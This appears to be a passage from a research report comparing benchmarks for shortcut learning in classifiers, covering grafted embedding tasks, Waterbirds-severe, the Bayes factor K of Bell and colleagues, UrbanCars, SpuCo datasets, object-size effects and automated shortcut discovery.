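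Research on in-context learning of numerical functions does not test shortcuts, but it describes similar failures and offers other explanations. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer a linear function from 50 examples. Each function's ten weights define a direction in space, and the training directions all lay within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. When this angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new functions from the same region and poorly on functions outside it. Above that angle, they did well in every direction, including those far from any they had trained on.

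Training on many tasks does not ensure that a learner will generalise. Goddard and colleagues drew a new function for every training sequence, but the functions came from a narrow range and the learner still specialised. The four million grafted tasks may be similarly narrow, because one recipe produced them all. If so, adding other kinds of spurious feature to the training tasks should help more than adding more grafts. Goddard and colleagues' specialised transformers also beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for their problem, when they had few examples, so specialisation can improve scores on familiar tasks while making a learner worse on others.

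*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) mathematically analyses a simplified transformer trained on data with a fixed covariance, the pattern of spread and correlation among the inputs. The model builds this pattern into its weights instead of estimating it from the examples. If the inputs have variance λ along some direction in training and λ′ in the test, then with enough examples, each of the model's L layers multiplies the error along that direction by (1 − λ′/λ). The error therefore vanishes if the variances are equal, and grows with every layer if λ′ is more than twice λ.

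An added vector has this effect because it greatly increases the variance along one direction. Taken literally, though, the theory predicts failure at vector lengths that are far too small. If the vector points in a random direction, the original variance along it is at most about 1/768 of the squared embedding length, and the vector adds r². The variance would double at r = 0.036, when the vector is about 4% as long as an average embedding, but the learner still worked at 40%. The real transformer has nonlinear attention and rescales its inputs, so the theory is mainly useful here for describing how such a failure could arise.

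Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, observed sudden failures when they changed the scale of a problem. They trained transformers to infer polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, tripling this range at test time raised the mean squared error from 0.000009 to 0.62. Least squares remained exact, and the error of a standard kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples, rose only from 0.002 to 0.022.

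Naim and colleagues attribute the failures to two features of the architecture. The first is normalisation before the output, which limits how large a prediction can be. This is a serious problem in regression but not in binary classification. The second is that attention can concentrate on a small part of the input, which could affect Waterbirds-severe. If the added vector dominates the embeddings, a query will most resemble the labelled examples on the same background. Nine in ten of these belong to the same class, so a learner that attended mainly to them would misclassify minority queries. Measuring where the learner's attention goes as the vector grows would test this directly.

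### Shuffled dimensions help on grafts and hurt on the strong cue

Any explanation also has to account for the effect of shuffling. Among learners trained on grafts with balanced queries but no group labels or repeated examples, shuffling had these effects:

| Test | Labelled examples | Without shuffling | With shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafted tasks, unseen classes | 400 | 94.89% | 98.55% |
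| Waterbirds | 256 | 84.63% | 89.98% |
| Waterbirds-severe | 256 | 63.77% | 0.03% |

Shuffling improved accuracy on the grafted tasks and on Waterbirds, but reduced it to almost zero in the worst group of Waterbirds-severe. The score of 63.77% in that group without shuffling varied by about 12 points between training runs and isn't far above guessing. But all four versions without shuffling and with balanced queries scored between 62% and 64%, while no version with shuffling averaged above 2.4%.

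Harutyunyan and colleagues leave this as an open question. A learner trained without shuffling may store in its weights which combinations of DINOv2 dimensions usually distinguish species, so a vector in an unrelated direction would have less influence on its predictions. A learner trained with shuffling can't store this, so it has to treat the largest pattern in the labelled examples as potentially relevant. The results on ordinary Waterbirds fit this explanation. With only four examples, when stored knowledge should matter most, the learner trained without shuffling scored 69.75%, compared with 66.09% for the one trained with shuffling, although the scores without shuffling varied considerably between runs.

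If this is right, the property that makes the learner adaptable also makes it vulnerable to a strong cue. Choosing between these learners by their scores on grafted tasks would favor the one that fails more completely on Waterbirds-severe.

These results come from one team's experiments with one encoder, one source of photographs and, for the grafted tasks, one size of transformer. As of December 2026, no later study appears to have reused the grafting operation. The closest work is by Vlontzos and colleagues, who swap columns in the labelled examples of tabular learners. Their discussion of related research doesn't mention grafting, and they seem to have arrived at the idea independently.

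## Whether scores carry over to other shortcuts

The in-context learner that scored highest on grafted tasks got almost every query wrong in its worst group on Waterbirds-severe. A classifier can therefore score well with one planted feature and still rely almost entirely on another. Studies that used other tests and ordinary training methods have found similar reversals.

### Established tests disagree about the best method

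*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds was DFR (deep feature reweighting), which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced groups. DFR was second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and dim light. Across all the methods, scores on the two tests were negatively correlated.

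The methods' scores varied about as much on Waterbirds as on NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points around averages of 78.4% and 37.8%. The two tests therefore did not disagree because one was so easy that every method did well on it.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful test:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
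- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the test should rank methods much as similar tests do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

They measure the first two with standard deviations, one of ERM's results across groups and the other of worst-group accuracy across methods. Convergent validity also requires a way to tell which tests are similar.

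### Measuring difficulty with the Bayes factor K

For this purpose, Bell and colleagues compare two versions of the same network. One uses ERM. The other gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which penalises reliance on the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land only 1.4. The Bayes factor K compares how well the two networks predict the labels in the worst test group:

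K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, ERM network) ].

A high K means the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. The published values are small enough to suggest that they are averages per example. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, K would be 1.39 if the reweighted network typically gave the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM network gave it 0.2.

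Counting how often the feature and label occur together would be simpler, but it ignores how easily a network can learn each of them. Bell and colleagues checked that K responds to both by altering the data:

- Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA raised K.
- Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K, unless background and label were uncorrelated to begin with.
- Adding noise to the birds raised K, because the background became relatively more useful.
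- Randomly changing the background labels made K less able to detect the correlation.

Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by GroupDRO gave almost the same values (correlation 0.97). Bell and colleagues also made two datasets as checks. Citybirds, which puts the Waterbirds birds in urban and rural scenes, had the same K as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants had a low K. Its spurious feature is the continent where the photograph was taken, which is hard to tell from a picture.

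The table gives their results for ten tests. The two middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points, and a higher number in the last column means better agreement with tests of similar K.

| Test | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
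| ImageNetBG (objects, backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
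| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants lack convergent validity. The best method varied even between near-identical tests. In their own runs, LISA did best on Waterbirds, while reweighting did best on Citybirds.

The figures for convergent validity need some caution. Waterbirds and Citybirds are nearly the same test, with the same birds and group sizes, which probably raises both scores. K also compares two of the methods that the tests rank, so tests with similar K will agree to some extent by construction. The conclusion about MultiNLI depends on comparing a language network's K with those of image networks, a comparison that Bell and colleagues rule out later in the paper.

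They also tested K as a guide to choosing a method. For each of eight datasets, they picked the method that had done best on the valid test with the closest K. They compared this choice with the method that had the highest average over all tests (GroupDRO) and the one that had the highest average over valid tests only (a method that resamples the training data). The closest-test choice did best on four datasets and tied for best on a fifth. But on average across the eight datasets, it beat GroupDRO by 0.3 points and trailed resampling by 0.5, mainly because of a poor choice on MetaShift. The results therefore support discarding weak tests more than they support matching by K.

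### Grafted tasks by the same standards

Neither Bell's group nor Harutyunyan's applied these requirements to grafted tasks, so the application below is this report's own. It allows only a rough comparison of magnitudes, because Bell's group trained whole networks and the grafting experiments used frozen embeddings.

With 400 labelled examples, ERM classified 98.43% of minority queries correctly. Even if it got every majority query right, the standard deviation across the four groups would be below 1 point. The standard deviation is 12.65 for Waterbirds and 0.65 for ImageNetBG, which failed this standard. By the same standard, the grafted tasks hardly make ERM fail.

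These scores also separate methods poorly. The minority-group accuracies of the five methods compared earlier have a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points, little more than the sampling error, compared with about 8 points for five methods on Waterbirds-severe. When accuracy is close to 100%, a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative difference in error rate, but detecting it takes thousands of queries because there are so few errors.

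This verdict applies only to the published settings, since larger or better-chosen blocks could produce harder tasks.

Establishing convergent validity would require K and scores for many more methods. The gap between GroupDRO and ERM, which gives a rough indication of K, is 0.6 points on the grafted tasks and 11.2 on Waterbirds-severe. If Bell's group is right, we should not expect rankings on two such different tests to agree. GroupDRO still ranked first among the three conventional methods on grafts, Waterbirds-severe and CelebA. But 1-NN ranked last on Waterbirds-severe and CelebA, although it beat ERM on grafts and beat both ERM and GroupDRO on Waterbirds.

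### A feature that is spurious by decree

Making grafts stronger raises the more basic objection that a grafted test can count a response to real evidence as an error. The block in a grafted cat is evidence for "dog", and it is spurious only because the experimenter kept the label "cat".

The objection gets stronger as the swapped block gets larger. "Cat" still seems a fair label after 100 of the 768 numbers are swapped for a dog's, but after 700 are swapped, keeping that label would mean counting the sensible answer, "dog", as an error. The grafting operation doesn't determine how many numbers can be swapped before the label becomes wrong.

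Control over the label makes the grafting test exact, because the result does not depend on anyone's judgement of a picture. The 40 grafted examples in a full task also give a learner evidence of the rule that the label follows the remaining dimensions.

Other tests also involve decisions of this kind. Someone chose to label Waterbirds images by bird rather than by scenery, and Harutyunyan and colleagues reversed the two roles just by changing the labels. In Waterbirds, though, people can see both the bird and the scenery, so either set of labels describes something in the picture.

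The defence is valid for comparisons between classifiers. If two classifiers learn from the same grafted examples and one follows the block more closely, that difference is real whichever label is correct for the animal. A change in prediction after a swap is also real. But the test cannot show that a classifier that follows the block is wrong about animals, or that it would do better on ordinary photographs if it stopped following the block.

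The published grafts were small enough that the kept labels were mostly uncontroversial. Even with only four ungrafted examples to learn from, 1-NN predicted the kept label for 92% of minority queries. The grafts' small size also made them a weak test. Grafting a larger random block would strengthen the shortcut but also make the label more arbitrary. Adding a vector, as in Waterbirds-severe, avoids this problem because the vector is not evidence for either class.

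### Reducing one shortcut can increase another

Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one type of spurious feature and suggest planting several in future tasks. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues show why this matters through experiments with two planted features. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object beside each car. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. An alley or a fire hydrant suggests an urban car, and a forest road or a cow suggests a country car.

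In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one misleads in 9.5%, and both mislead in only 0.25%. The table shows how many points accuracy falls on test images with misleading features, compared with accuracy on data like the training set:

| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
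|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, labels for both features | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

With labels for only one feature, GroupDRO reduced reliance on that feature but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the other. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show this because it reflects performance on images where both features are misleading, and GroupDRO did better than ERM on those images in every version. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate gap for each feature.

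The same happened with methods that guess the groups. JTT ("just train twice") trains a first network briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples that network got wrong. Which shortcut JTT reduced depended on how many passes the first network made through the data. After one pass, the first network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. When JTT used this network, the loss from a misleading background was 8.1 points and from a misleading object 13.3. After two passes, both match rates were about 71%, and the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

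A grafted task has one planted block, plus any shortcuts already in the photographs. A learner that relies less on the block might rely more on the scenery behind the animals, and the test would not detect this because it treats all the other dimensions as core. An experimenter could check for this trade-off by grafting two separate blocks. With an independent 10% ratio for each, a class of 200 would have on average 162 ordinary examples, 18 with only the first block grafted, 18 with only the second and 2 with both. Larger classes would help, since two examples are very few to learn from.

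### More classes and features that are learned later

Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes each, and networks learn their spurious features very early in training. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue that such tests are too simple in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. They made two four-class datasets, SpuCoAnimals (8 groups) and SpuCoSun (16 groups), and trained over 5,000 models on these and three older datasets. More groups made it harder for every method to close the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. With more classes, improving worst-group accuracy tended to lower average accuracy more.

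SpuCoSun has two versions, one with a spurious feature that varies little, which networks learn quickly, and one with a more varied feature that they learn more slowly, though it is still easier to learn than the class. Joshi and colleagues conclude that slowly learned features are harder for methods that infer the groups, but this holds for two of the three methods. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was larger with the slow feature for JTT (33.0 points against 21.6 with the fast one) and SPARE (18.1 against 12.8), but smaller for EIIL (10.2 against 14.6).

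Grafted tasks cannot test this distinction in their present form, because nothing in them would make a classifier learn the block much later than the other dimensions. The number of classes would be easier to change. With four classes, each grafted example could take its block from any of the three other classes. Counting ungrafted examples, that gives 16 combinations of label and block, as many as in SpuCoSun.

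### The same background matters more behind a small object

A single test also fixes how prominent the core feature is. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects back at three sizes. They placed each object in the centre or a corner, on its original background or a random one. ConvNeXt-Base, an image network with 85.9% accuracy on the normal test images, scored as follows:

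| Object's share of the image | Centre, original background | Centre, random background | Corner, original background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

For centred objects, changing the background lowered performance by 12 points at the largest size and 39 at the smallest. Performance declines down each column partly because small objects have less detail, but that affects both backgrounds. The growing difference between them shows that the network depended more on the background when the object was small. Position had a weaker effect.

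Methods for reducing shortcuts helped little. DFR scored 59.8% on the hardest combinations, small and medium-sized objects on random backgrounds, compared with 57.6% for ERM. But it scored lower than ERM by a similar amount on the easiest combinations, so their overall averages were almost identical.

The photographs used in grafted tasks show animals at different sizes, but the encoder processes them before the experimenter grafts any features. The experimenter could still sort the queries by the animal's size and score each group separately. If the embeddings of small animals contain less evidence about the species, the same grafted block should mislead a classifier more often on those queries.

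### Tests built around shortcuts found in real data

Instead of planting a feature, a test can look for one that a model already uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The system keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier becomes less confident in the label associated with the pattern, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 still had the correct label.

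On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including negation and words shared by the two sentences. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although this pairing multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. A model therefore may not use a pattern even if it correlates strongly with a label in the data.

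The two models' results also show that robustness to one shortcut is a poor predictor of robustness to another. With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored 74% and BERT about 52% on HANS, a test in which shared words can be misleading. But on CivilComments, where mentions of groups such as religions correlate with the label "toxic", RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was three points lower than BERT's. DFR was the best correction method on CivilComments but did no better than ordinary training on the sentence pairs.

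In two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns and found that BERT relied on none of them. The patterns were mostly words that express sentiment. The rewriting had to preserve the sentiment, so a word like "terrible" could be replaced by another negative word, and the result does not mean that BERT ignores such words. Ravuru and Srivastava regard such words as part of the task, not as shortcuts. A grafted block was likewise part of the evidence for a class before it was grafted, so a search of this kind should not be expected to flag it in the original data.

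Such a search misses any pattern that a short program cannot express, including topic and style. Rewriting a sentence can also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur in one example, the system removes them together, so the measured effect is only an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

Another approach selects real examples without altering them. In *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang used a captioning model to list what appears in each photograph. For each small task, they chose labelled examples of a class that share an attribute, such as water, and test images of that class that lack it. The test images often have an attribute that is associated with a different class in the labelled examples. Like grafting, this produces thousands of tasks with different misleading features.

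With five labelled examples per class, accuracy on the worst class averaged 15 to 26 points lower in tasks with a misleading attribute than in tasks drawn at random from the same collection of photographs, depending on the collection. However, the ten methods ranked almost the same on both kinds of task, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. The scores seem to reflect mostly general ability, although Zheng and colleagues see new information in the remaining differences. As in the smallest grafted tasks, no labelled example contradicts the misleading attribute, so a classifier cannot learn from the examples that the attribute is unreliable.

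Tests based on discovered shortcuts can show that a particular model relies on a pattern found in real data. However, they give experimenters less control over the pattern's strength and cannot rule out shortcuts that the search missed. A grafted test lets experimenters set the strength exactly, but the grafted feature may never cause errors outside the experiment.

An experimenter can combine the two by first discovering a shortcut and then planting it. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, while none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. They added a similar watermark to every validation image. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points. For cartons alone, accuracy rose by 27 points on average. Because each image was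 tested with and without the watermark, the changes must come from the watermark, which the models could have learned to associate with cartons from the training pictures. Grafting along the directions that represent a known shortcut, as described earlier for single traits, would do something similar with embeddings.
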